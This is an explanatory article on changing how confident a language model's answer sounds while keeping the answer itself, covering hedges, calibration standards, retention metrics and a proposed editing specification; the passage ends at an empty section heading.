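# Changing how confident a model's answer sounds without changing the answer

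## The task and the terms it uses

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers questions in ordinary sentences, which also give an impression of how sure the model is. Since at least 2020, researchers have looked for ways to change that impression without changing the answer. This is hard because the same few words usually express both.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the largest city in California and it replies, "It is Los Angeles." An editor who wants a less certain tone might change this to "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used that sentence in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* to illustrate the kind of reply they wanted. The edit changes the tone but keeps the answer. If the edit were instead "I'm not sure, but my guess is San Diego", the tone would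 be right but the answer would now be wrong, and someone who checked only the tone would miss the error.

The answer content of a reply is what it asserts in response to the question, apart from how sure it sounds. The first two replies have the same answer content, that the city is Los Angeles. Linguistic confidence is how sure a reply sounds to a reader who judges from the wording alone. It doesn't depend on whether the reply is true, so "It is definitely San Diego" has high linguistic confidence even if the city is not San Diego. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures linguistic confidence with a panel of language models that score a sentence from 0 to 100 and are told to ignore what they know about its subject.

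A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers linguistic confidence, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Studies differ on which words count as hedges. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which compares hedged, neutral and confident versions of the same text, counts "might" and "possibly" as hedged but "likely" as neutral. Under the definition above, "likely" is also a hedge, since it sounds less sure than a plain statement. The original answer is the reply before anyone edited its confidence wording.

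The San Diego problem occurs in real output. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, OLMo2 13B, who directed "Two of Us". Under an ordinary prompt, the model named Bruce Beresford without hedging. When the prompt also asked it to express uncertainty, it named John Henderson and added that it could not be certain. A version the researchers had trained to hedge answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. All three set-ups named Woody Allen when asked about "Anything Else", probably because the model's answer to that question was more settled. In repeated samples about "Two of Us", the hedging version also named Roger Michell, David Burrows and Penny Marshall, so it hardly had a consistent answer to preserve.

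### Why anyone wants the edit

The oldest reason for changing how confident a model sounds is that models give wrong answers without expressing doubt. Mielke and colleagues tested BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, on trivia questions and found that it answered 4.8% correctly. It sounded confident in 29.45% of its answers, and about 14% of those confident answers were right. Current models answer far more questions correctly, but they still give most of their wrong answers without a warning.

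The best recent figures on this come from Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*. They put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download): gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Gemma 3 27B and the newer Gemma 4 31B. They asked each question in a complete form and in one that omitted its subject, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The instructions called for accurate and concise answers and did not mention confidence. Two authors then coded the wording of each reply by hand as hedged, qualified or assertive.

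The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, so a reader who doubted only hedged answers would have missed most of the errors. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were still more likely to be wrong: 64.0% of them were, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. The defective questions do not explain this difference, because on complete questions alone the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers and 8.2% of their correct ones.

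"Unhedged" means that the raters did not code the answer as hedged. Their middle category, "qualified", included plain statements as well as answers with words such as "likely" and "generally", so the share of errors with no softening word at all must be somewhat below 75.3%. Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The raters agreed poorly at first (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), then reread their definitions, scored the answers for hedging again and agreed completely. The request for concise answers may also have suppressed some hedges. The comparison between wrong and correct answers seems more reliable than the 75.3% figure, since the same coding rule applied to both.

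Hedges matter because people act on them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a user study of people working with an AI partner, the researchers hedged exactly the turns they knew were wrong. Acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the correct turns, which were not hedged, went from 79% to 74%, which was not a statistically significant change. In another condition, the system chose where to hedge, and it hedged 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. On the 13 correct turns, its apparent confidence dropped from 87.5 to 35.2, as it would after any hedge, but people also became less inclined to think the turns were correct.

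Hedging does not fix some of the errors that a model states flatly. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, it reports that several of them presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Adding "in England" to such a reply corrects its answer content, while adding "probably" only makes the same mistake sound less confident.

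The opposite complaint is that models hedge answers they have good reason to state plainly. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly chose looking into sunlight as a way to bring on a sneeze, but hedged with "I think" and "not completely confident". Repeated samples had agreed on that answer, so only the wording expressed doubt. Similarly, when the prompt invited uncertainty, OLMo2 named Woody Allen as the director of the film "Anything Else" but added that there might have been a co-director. Researchers picked these single examples as illustrations, and the evidence that over-hedging is common is thinner than the evidence on errors stated without hedging. Product teams evidently hear both complaints. In its March 2026 announcement of *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, OpenAI promised fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", though its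 examples mostly concern refusals and disclaimers rather than doubts about facts.

Different products also need different registers. Mielke and colleagues imagined a chatbot that is very open about its ignorance in sensitive settings, voices doubt elsewhere to leave room for the other person's view, and commits to an answer in casual talk, where a goofy mistake does no harm. No single tone fixed in training would suit all of these settings. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, therefore split the work in two. They train the model once to attach a numerical confidence score to each sentence, and a separate rewriting step turns the scores into hedges that fit the audience, so the model doesn't need retraining for a new audience. Developers must also choose whether the confidence an answer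 expresses should match how often such answers are correct (factual calibration) or how confident the model is in them (faithful calibration).

### Fine-tuning and control tokens

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on examples of some desired behaviour. Each example pairs an input with the reply the model should give, and training adjusts the parameters to make such replies more probable. Fine-tuning a model to hedge took Eikema and colleagues only about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. However, nothing in the procedure limits the change to tone. If the example replies hedge more than the model used to and also tend to give different answers, the model will learn both habits.

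A control token is a special symbol added to a model's input to indicate a property the output should have. During fine-tuning, each example includes the token that matches its reply, such as one token for confident replies and another for doubtful ones. The token has no meaning to the model at first, but after enough examples the model learns to associate it with that tone. Whoever runs the model can then request the tone by adding the token to a new question. This lets one model answer in several tones, and switching between them only requires changing the token. Mielke and colleagues used three control tokens, one each for replies that admit ignorance, express uncertainty or sound confident.

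### Measuring an edit

This kind of edit needs two measures because it can succeed in one way and fail in another. Control success is the share of outputs that show the requested level of linguistic confidence. Answer retention is the share of original answers that survive the edit, though some studies count only the originals that were correct. A program that replied "I'm not sure, but my guess is San Diego" to every question would have perfect control success whenever doubt was requested, but almost no retention. Returning every original answer untouched would give perfect retention without changing the tone.

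Many studies also report net accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct after the edit. Readers can easily mistake it for retention. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 answers are correct before an edit that makes every reply sound less sure. The edit also turns 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, so net accuracy stays at 50% even though at least 100 answers changed.

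| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before (500) | 450 | 50 |
| Wrong before (500) | 50 | 450 |

Net accuracy is 50% both before and after the edit, but at least 100 answers changed, and retention among the originally correct answers is 450 out of 500, or 90%. More answers may have changed, because some of the 450 that were wrong both times may have switched from one wrong city to another. Neither net accuracy nor the retention of correct answers would reflect such a switch. Detecting it requires comparing every edited answer with its original.

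The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. If *a* is accuracy before the edit, *r* the share of correct answers that stay correct, and *g* the share of wrong answers that become correct, then

net accuracy after the edit = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *g*.

In the invented case this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The formula also shows why net accuracy is a particularly poor guide for a weak model. BlenderBot started at 4.8%, so an edit that made half of its correct answers wrong would lower accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Accuracy would return to 4.8% if the edit also happened to correct about one in forty of the answers BlenderBot had got wrong.

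Such cancelling happens in practice. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits models that engineers had shrunk to make them cheaper to run. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the shrunken model and its original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those 145, some individual answers had switched between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers (17.17%) went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right. Gains and losses are more likely to balance by chance on such a small test, and the audit did not involve editing tone. But rewording the questions can have a similar effect. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), paraphrasing made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes largely offset each other in the final score.

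Control success and answer retention tend to conflict. A method that is free to write a fluent reply at the requested confidence can also choose a different answer. Mielke and colleagues had this problem with their first model, which received a question and a control token but no original answer. Setting the token often changed the content as well, so they added a second stage of training to preserve the answer. A method tied to the original text may instead fail to change the tone. The most cautious edit keeps every word and adds a phrase at the end, as in one variant that Eikema and colleagues tested. On the Beresford reply, it could produce "Bruce Beresford directed 'Two of Us.' It is unlikely." This keeps the answer but follows a flat assertion with a doubt, and the reader may reasonably wonder which to believe.

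## Deciding what counts as the answer and what counts as wording

Before editing anything, a team should write down what the edit must leave unchanged, because that determines whether adding "It is unlikely" to the Beresford reply preserves the answer. Prompts for rewriting models are often vague about this. The prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* includes an instruction to preserve the original meaning because only the tone is changing, but it doesn't specify which words carry meaning and which carry tone.

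### Two formal definitions

Eikema and colleagues define answer content with a function, *n*, that takes a reply and returns what it asserts, whatever the phrasing or hedging. For a question about who did something, *n* returns a standard name for that person. If *y* is the original reply and *f*(*y*) is the edited one, the edit preserves content when

*n*(*f*(*y*)) = *n*(*y*).

The edit that kept Los Angeles passes this test, and the one that guessed San Diego fails.

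It follows from the definition that edits that preserve content don't change how often each answer appears across a model's samples. Suppose a model names Woody Allen in 70% of its samples. If every edited reply keeps its original answer, 70% of the edited replies will also name Woody Allen. In symbols, Pr[*n*(*f*(*Y*)) = *a*] = Pr[*n*(*Y*) = *a*] for every answer *a*, where *Y* is a reply drawn at random from the model. Eikema and colleagues use this result to argue that their hedged training examples preserve the model's beliefs. However, the result assumes that each edit preserves content. They assume this is true when a template adds a phrase to the end of a reply. When a second model works the hedge into the sentence, it depends on how well that model preserves the content.

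To compute *n*, Eikema and colleagues had a language model read a question and two replies and decide whether the replies meant the same thing, ignoring any expressions of uncertainty. They checked this on ten questions by comparing the model's groups of equivalent replies with groups made by hand. The two groupings agreed on 96% of pairs, but most pairs probably contained obviously different answers, which are easy to tell apart. After correcting for chance agreement, the score was only 0.476, where 1 is perfect. So even for one-sentence replies, people and models can disagree about what the answer is.

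The other definition starts from the listener. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define the verbal uncertainty of an utterance *U*, given a context *C*, as

VU(*U* | *C*) = 1 − Pr(*P* | *U*, *C*),

where *P* is the proposition in question and Pr is the probability a listener would give it after hearing the utterance. In their example, the context is the question "What is the 29th largest city in England?" A listener would think Bournemouth more probable after hearing "Bournemouth" than after "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth". If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.5, to invent some numbers, the verbal uncertainties would be 0.1 and 0.5. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, had earlier used the listener's probability itself, which they call decisiveness.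 In practice, both groups ask a language model to score the wording.

The listener's probability cannot replace *n*, because it only makes sense for a fixed *P*. Suppose an edit turns "Bournemouth" into "Definitely Southampton". A listener would give Bournemouth a low probability, so the formula would count a wrong answer as extra doubt. A judge that extracts the proposition from each reply separately, like the one Yona and colleagues use, would find a confident answer and miss that the city had changed. A team therefore needs *n* to hold the answer fixed and the listener's probability to measure the change in tone.

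### Hedges below one half

The two definitions give different results for "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", OLMo2's reply after training. According to *n*, the answer is still Bryan Elsley. One example in the judging prompt that Eikema and colleagues wrote treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". But a listener who hears that Elsley is unlikely to be the director will conclude that somebody else probably was. With a yes-or-no question, the hedge reverses the answer, because "It is unlikely that the bridge is open" means "probably not".

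This happens fairly often. Eikema and colleagues matched hedges to the model's intrinsic confidence, using "unlikely" for values between 0.2 and 0.3 and "impossible" for values up to 0.1. On a test of 932 difficult questions, 54.2% of the trained model's replies fell under "impossible" or "almost impossible", and another 18.9% under "unlikely" or "somewhat doubtful". Nearly three quarters of the replies therefore gave an answer while indicating that it was probably wrong.

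Ignoring the direction of the hedge makes sense for their purpose of finding out whether training had changed the names the model comes up with, but it makes less sense for judging an edit that a user will read. When a question has many plausible answers, the model's best answer can easily have a probability below one half, and the edited reply should still present it as the best one. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" conveys about as much doubt as "unlikely" but still answers the question.

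### Replies with no answer

If the original reply is "I don't know" and someone asks for a more confident version, there is no answer to preserve. The editing model can write "I definitely don't know", which is useless, or it can invent an answer, which changes the content.

Researchers score replies that contain no answer in incompatible ways. Yona and colleagues leave them out because neither decisiveness nor confidence can be computed without an assertion. Ji and colleagues count them as highly uncertain. The scoring prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) assigns the maximum decisiveness, 1.0, to a reply that avoids the question. Suppose 10 replies out of 100 contain no answer and the other 90 have an average decisiveness of 0.6. The overall average is 0.60 if the non-answers are left out, 0.54 if each scores 0 and 0.64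 if each scores 1. The choice matters most for edits that add doubt, because asking a model to express doubt also produces more non-answers. In tests by Yona and colleagues, the share of non-answers rose from 1% under an ordinary prompt to 10% under one that asked the model to hedge when uncertain.

### Qualifiers inside the claim

Some words sound like hedges but limit what a sentence claims. In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk contrasts "Probably, the monstera wilted" with "The monstera sorta wilted". The first expresses less confidence that the houseplant wilted, while the second describes a different state of the plant. Linguists call words like "probably" shields and words like "sorta" approximators. Oxford Lifelong Learning's *Textual Example*, a teaching page on academic writing, classes "somewhat" in "somewhat less convincing" as an approximator.

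Research on language models sometimes blurs this distinction. A table of hedging language in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) lists "often" (in "Students often use smartphones") and "many" (in "Many students today find English") alongside "probably" and "might". Removing every hedge on that list would turn a claim about many students into one about students in general. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an audit of rewrites by language models, instead treats a switch from "often" to "always", or from an approximate ratio to an exact one, as a change to the claim. Judges sometimes miss such switches inside a longer rewrite. Adding a qualifier can distort a claim as much as removing one. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that its rewriting model commonly changed figures such as "30%" to "roughly 30%", which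 made the claims less precise and harder to prove false.

A practical test is whether the original and reworded versions would be right or wrong together once the facts are known. If the true figure is 27%, "exactly 30%" is wrong but "roughly 30%" is arguably right, so "roughly" is part of the answer. "Probably exactly 30%" is also wrong, even though the speaker was less committed to it, so "probably" is wording. "Some patients recovered" and "All patients recovered" are different answers, because if one patient stayed ill and the rest recovered, only the first would be right.

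*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) has a useful checklist of six ways to change the scope of a claim: widening the population, removing a condition, shifting tense or modality, strengthening a quantifier (a word such as "some" or "all"), removing a hedge, and extending the claim to a new domain. A confidence edit may have to remove a hedge, so a team would need to exempt that item. Modality is harder to classify because it covers words like "may".

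"The drug may cause drowsiness" can mean that the speaker is unsure whether the drug causes drowsiness, or that it makes some people drowsy, which the speaker may be quite sure of. Van Elswyk argues that whether such a word is a hedge depends on the preceding question. If someone asks which plant wilted, "The monstera might have wilted" is a hedged way of naming the monstera. If the question is whether the monstera might have wilted, the same sentence is a direct answer and "might" is part of it. Putting "I don't know. But..." in front distinguishes the two uses, because it sounds natural in the first exchange and contradictory in the second.

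His examples concern what is possible given someone's evidence, but his method also works for the properties of drugs. The "may" in "It may be the drug" expresses doubt when the question is "What made this patient drowsy?", but in an answer to "What side effects can this drug have?", "may" is part of the description of the drug. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) study certainty distortion in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They define it as an unintended change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that was meant to preserve meaning. They treat "there is evidence to suggest that X may cause Y" and "we conclude that X causes Y" as the same meaning at different levels of certainty. That is reasonable for the scientific finding they have in mind, but for a list of side effects it would let an editor remove part of the answer.

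Attributing a claim to somebody else raises a similar problem, because it hedges the answer but also changes its content. Van Elswyk points out that "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a hedged answer too. When OLMo2 softened its reply about "Two of Us" with "according to IMDb", it added a claim about what a film database contains, which could be false even if the name were right.

### Answering less precisely

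Replacing "in 1994" with "in the 1990s" also makes a reply safer, but unlike a hedge, it makes the reply true in more circumstances. If the event happened in 1996, "probably in 1994" is still wrong, while "in the 1990s" is right and can be stated with complete confidence.

Whether a check catches an edit that makes an answer less specific depends on how it compares answers. The equivalence prompt from Eikema and colleagues lists "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as different answers to where Barack Obama was born. When Yona and colleagues estimate confidence, they check only whether two answers contradict each other, and they count "August 4, 1961" as agreeing with "1961". If a team used that contradiction check to measure whether edits keep the answer, an editor could replace a year with a decade and still pass.

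In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) make replies vaguer on purpose. They treat uncertainty as a set of possible answers. A very confident speaker commits to one answer, a less confident speaker allows several, and one who says "I don't know" allows all of them. Their method writes a plain claim that covers the whole set, instead of attaching "possibly" to a single answer.

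The method starts by sampling 100 answers to a question from a model, grouping those that mean the same thing and counting each group. The most frequent answer forms the smallest set. A language model then builds larger sets by adding other answers, starting with those closest to the ones already included. If the most frequent answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because neighbouring years are easier to describe together. For each set, GPT-4o writes a claim meant to cover the answers in the set and exclude the rest. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the claims went from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to "a major cultural and historical center in Ukraine".

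The remaining choice is how vague to be. Jiang and colleagues set a threshold, λ, for how many of the 100 sampled answers the claim must cover, and choose it with a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. The procedure takes questions with known answers and tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate is above a limit ε. It keeps only the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. The guarantee is

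Pr(*R*(λ) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α,

where *R*(λ) is the expected share of false replies at the chosen threshold. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that the procedure has picked a setting with no more than 20% false replies. This covers the average over questions like those used for calibration, so it cannot vouch for any one reply or for a very different set of questions.

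The error rates stayed within the guarantee on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 found them hard, and on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches. They also stayed close to its limit, which suggests that the method was not just producing claims too vague to be wrong. On SimpleQA, the method did much better than having the model decline the questions it was least certain about. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small open model using the method was more factual than GPT-4o. But the grading did not penalise vagueness, so the small model had an easier task than a model that named a specific person or date. Their measure of informativeness fell steadily as factual accuracy rose.

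They also trained Llama 3 8B to do the rewriting directly, without the 100 samples. On claims from biographies, the trained versions raised factual accuracy and followed the requested level of confidence better than the untrained model. The untrained model did not reliably do so when it was only told to be less specific.

For some uses, a vague claim that is probably true is better than a specific one with a warning, but someone who needs a year to search an archive can do more with "probably 1994" than with "the 1990s". Either way, the vaguer reply has different answer content by the definition of *n*, so a team that wants this kind of edit should ask for it separately and not count it as a change of tone.

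### Whether style and content can be separated at all

Earlier research on text style transfer faced a broader version of this problem. Toshevska and Gievska (2021), in *A Review of Text Style Transfer using Deep Learning*, describe the task as rewriting a sentence in a new style, such as a more formal or polite one, while keeping its explicit meaning. But researchers have used "style" very broadly. One of the review's examples turns a restaurant review with "horrible staff and very rude workers" into one with "awesome staff", which makes a different claim about the restaurant. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, question whether sentiment is a style and observe that the field mostly defines style by the labels in its datasets.

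Many early systems tried to separate style from content inside the model. They turned a sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent only its content, then generated a new sentence from those numbers and a chosen style. In *Disentangled Representation Learning for Non-Parallel Text Style Transfer*, John and Bahuleyan (2018) reported that their system separated the two and improved both style transfer and content preservation. But Lample and colleagues found that style remained in the numbers produced by a system by Fu and colleagues, which had been trained to hide style from a classifier. A new classifier trained on those supposedly style-free numbers easily recovered the style.

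Hu and colleagues consider the question open, partly because that experiment examined only one system. They also point out that style and subject go together in real text, so separating them is likely to be hard. Most people like pizza, so reviews that mention pizza tend to be positive, and a model has trouble distinguishing the sentiment from the subject. Hedging could have the same problem. If the hedging in a model's training examples appears mostly alongside obscure people's names, the model may learn to associate doubt with those names.

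Lample and colleagues replied that style transfer doesn't need the separation, and later systems changed style without attempting it. This seems right for confidence edits. The condition *n*(*f*(*y*)) = *n*(*y*) compares the text before and after the edit, so a team can check it without knowing how the model represents either sentence internally. A method can pass often enough to be useful even if its internal representations are thoroughly mixed. Still, measurements from style transfer show that stronger changes of style often lose some content. Even perfect internal separation wouldn't settle what "may" means in an ambiguous sentence, so the editor also needs the question and a rule for doubtful cases.

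### A specification

The prompt for control edits in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* is a good starting point. It requires the edited claim to hold for the same population and conditions, and forbids adding facts, removing facts or mentioning sources. It also forbids changes of modality, so it needs adapting for edits that are supposed to change hedges. A team could adopt these rules:

1. List every assertion the reply makes in answer to the question, without its hedges. Lock the names, dates and numbers, along with qualifiers such as "roughly", "some" and "often".
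2. Mark as wording only the expressions that show how sure the speaker is of a listed assertion. Use the question to decide, and lock any word that remains ambiguous.
3. Add, remove or replace only the marked wording. Do not add sources or make an assertion more or less precise.
4. If the requested confidence is below one half, present the answer as a best guess that may well be wrong. Do not write that it is unlikely.
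5. If the reply contains no answer, return it unchanged and count it separately.

Suppose a user asks, "What side effects can this drug have?" and the model answers, "The drug may cause headaches. They affected roughly 10% of patients in the trial, and I think they usually pass within a day." The question is about what the drug can do, so "may" is part of the answer, as are "roughly" and "usually". Only "I think" is wording. A rewrite meant to sound more confident can therefore remove only those two words, while one meant to sound less confident can add similar hedges elsewhere.

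| Request | Edited reply | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| More confident | The drug may cause headaches. They affected roughly 10% of patients in the trial, and they usually pass within a day. | Accept: removes only "I think" |
| More confident | The drug causes headaches. They affected exactly 10% of patients in the trial, and they always pass within a day. | Reject: changes three locked qualifiers |
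| Less confident | I'm not certain, but I believe the drug may cause headaches. As far as I know, they affected roughly 10% of patients in the trial, and my guess is that they usually pass within a day. | Accept: adds doubt and keeps every assertion |
| Less confident | The drug may cause headaches in a minority of patients, and I think they usually pass fairly soon. | Reject: replaces the figure and the duration with vaguer ones |

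## Choosing how confident the edited answer should sound

Besides rules about which words may change, each edit needs a target for how confident the answer should sound. An editor told only to "make replies less confident" would soften an answer the model gives every time as much as one it is guessing. The target is usually a number between 0 and 1, and the team has to decide what that number should measure.

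### Two standards for the target

Factual calibration matches how confident an answer sounds to the probability that it is correct. If a team uses "probably" to mean 70%, about 70% of the answers that contain it should be right. Faithful calibration matches how confident an answer sounds to the model's intrinsic confidence, so a reply should sound sure if the model keeps giving the same answer and unsure if its answers vary.

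The standards conflict when a model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all 100 samples. A faithful edit would read "It is certainly Sydney", since nothing in the samples suggests doubt. A factually calibrated edit should express strong doubt, but only information from outside the samples could reveal the mistake.

Eikema and colleagues chose the faithful standard, and they acknowledge that a model can meet it and still be confidently wrong. They think correctness should come from the original training, and hedges should only reflect how settled the model's answers are. They object that factual calibration ties confidence to error rates over a whole dataset. A model that gets 70% of its answers right could attach "70% sure" to every one of them and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone find the wrong 30%. They also warn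 that training for factual calibration can add new knowledge to a model and displace its original beliefs, which is a drawback when the answers are supposed to stay fixed. But most people who read "certainly" will take it as a claim about Australia, not about the model's samples. Faithful confidence helps them only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct.

### Where the number comes from

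A team that wants factual calibration can train a small extra model to estimate the probability that an answer is right, as Mielke and colleagues did for BlenderBot. This correctness predictor learns from answers marked right or wrong. If the main model consistently gets a type of question wrong, the predictor can learn to give those answers a low probability, though probably only if the marked answers include enough examples of that type.

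Agreement among repeated samples requires no marked answers. Eikema and colleagues follow Yona and colleagues in defining the confidence of an assertion *a*, given a question *x*, as

*C*(*a*) = 1 − Pr(*Y* contradicts *a* | *x*),

where *Y* is another reply sampled from the model. To estimate this, a program samples several replies and a second model judges whether each one contradicts *a*. If 4 of 10 comparison samples contradict the answer, its confidence is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6, which Eikema and colleagues express as "likely". The comparison has to leave out the reply being tested. A reply never contradicts itself, so including it would raise the confidence to 1 − 4/11, or 0.64.

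Ten samples give only a rough estimate. With 4 contradictions in 10, a standard 95% interval for the true confidence runs from about 0.31 to 0.83, or from "somewhat doubtful" to "very likely" on the same scale. The formula also counts a non-answer as agreement. If a model names Los Angeles in four comparison samples and replies "I don't know" in the other six, no sample contradicts Los Angeles, so the answer gets a confidence of 1. This is another reason to count non-answers separately.

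Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes the least compute. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compares these stated numbers with a measure of how much sampled answers vary in meaning. It scores both by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. On SimpleQA, the sampling measure had the smaller error for eight of the nine models tested both ways, but its error still ranged from 22 to 60 percentage points. GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of SimpleQA right, so much of this error probably comes from models repeating the same wrong answer across samples, as in the Sydney example.

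The best source also depended on the model. The researchers calculated the chance that a correct answer would have higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Claude Sonnet 4, this was 0.49 with stated numbers but 0.82 with the hedges the model wrote when prompted to hedge if unsure. For GPT-5, it was 0.72 with stated numbers and 0.53 with hedges. These are 2025 models, so a team using a newer one would have to repeat the comparison.

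Stated confidence can also change with the conversation. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in various roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy varied widely, with calibration errors of up to 44%.

A team that has some answers marked right or wrong can adjust whichever number it uses. If answers with perfect agreement are right 75% of the time, their target becomes 0.75. This corrects the average, but it cannot separate Sydney from the correct answers in the same group. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* shows this limitation. GPT-4.1 had to pick the puzzle piece that a person described. It gave its choices an average probability of 0.97 but got 53% of them right. A standard adjustment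 lowered the average to 0.53, but the adjusted probabilities were no better at distinguishing right choices from wrong ones. They scored 0.62 on the same scale as above, compared with 0.64 before.

### From a number to a phrase

Someone then has to decide which words express a confidence of 0.6. Eikema and colleagues based their main list on a meta-analysis of how people match phrases to probabilities, and later trained a model on an alternative list.

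| Confidence | Main list | Alternative list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | Highly improbable |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | Improbable |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | Doubtful |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | Uncertain |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | Maybe |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | Reasonably possible |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | Good chance |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | Highly probable |
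| 0.90 to 1 | Certain | Definite |

A value on a boundary takes the lower phrase. The two lists produced similar faithfulness scores, 0.78 for the main list and 0.80 for the alternative, where 1 is perfect. However, the researchers changed the examples in the scoring prompt to match the list in use. The result shows that a model can learn either list, but not that people hear "likely" and "reasonably possible" as the same level of confidence. The threshold in the bottom row is also lenient, because an answer still counts as "certain" when 1 in 20 samples contradicts it.

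Any such list is limited because readers disagree about what the phrases mean. According to research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The average falls in the right row of the table, but a reader at either extreme would still misjudge the intended confidence. People also take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two conditions are equally common. They may also read a hedge as politeness, since speakers often soften statements they are sure of, particularly to someone of higher status.

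The largest dataset of these readings for model-written sentences comes from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (September 2025). The researchers took 200 SimpleQA questions with their correct answers and had four models write each answer at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain. They then drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences at random. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how confident each sentence sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per sentence.

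The researchers then calculated the average rating for each intended confidence level, using workers who had reliably followed the instructions, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of that average. That left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. Only 1,622 sentences still had at least three ratings, and these became the final test set. It included 988 sentences meant to sound moderately confident, 64 highly confident and 11 completely uncertain. The filter removed careless ratings, but it must also have removed honest disagreement, so the dataset shows how people typically read a phrase better than it shows how much their readings differ. The researchers concede that one person could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% and another as 70%.

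The example sentences also mix changes in tone with changes in content. The prompt required the same core answer at every level, but for a pianist invited to the White House at 20, a low-confidence version gives his age as "around 20", which is less precise as well as less confident.

The dataset is still useful for checking edits. The researchers trained a small model on other human-rated sentences to predict how confident a sentence sounds. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points out of 100, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 given a direct scoring prompt. The small model had an advantage because it learned from ratings that had passed the same filter as the test ratings, but it also costs almost nothing to run.

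Language models have trouble turning numbers into words as well. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of 100 simulated predictions of an event's probability. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the predictions were. The models usually made the same choice when given the same input again, but they often chose a stronger phrase for a lower number, especially for uncertainty. Giving them the summary numbers did not fix this. The paper's score also penalised models for leaving some phrases unused, so it doesn't measure wrong ordering alone. Even so, it seems safer to have an ordinary program look up the phrase in a table, and to use a language model only to fit the phrase into the sentence.

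### What hedges do to readers

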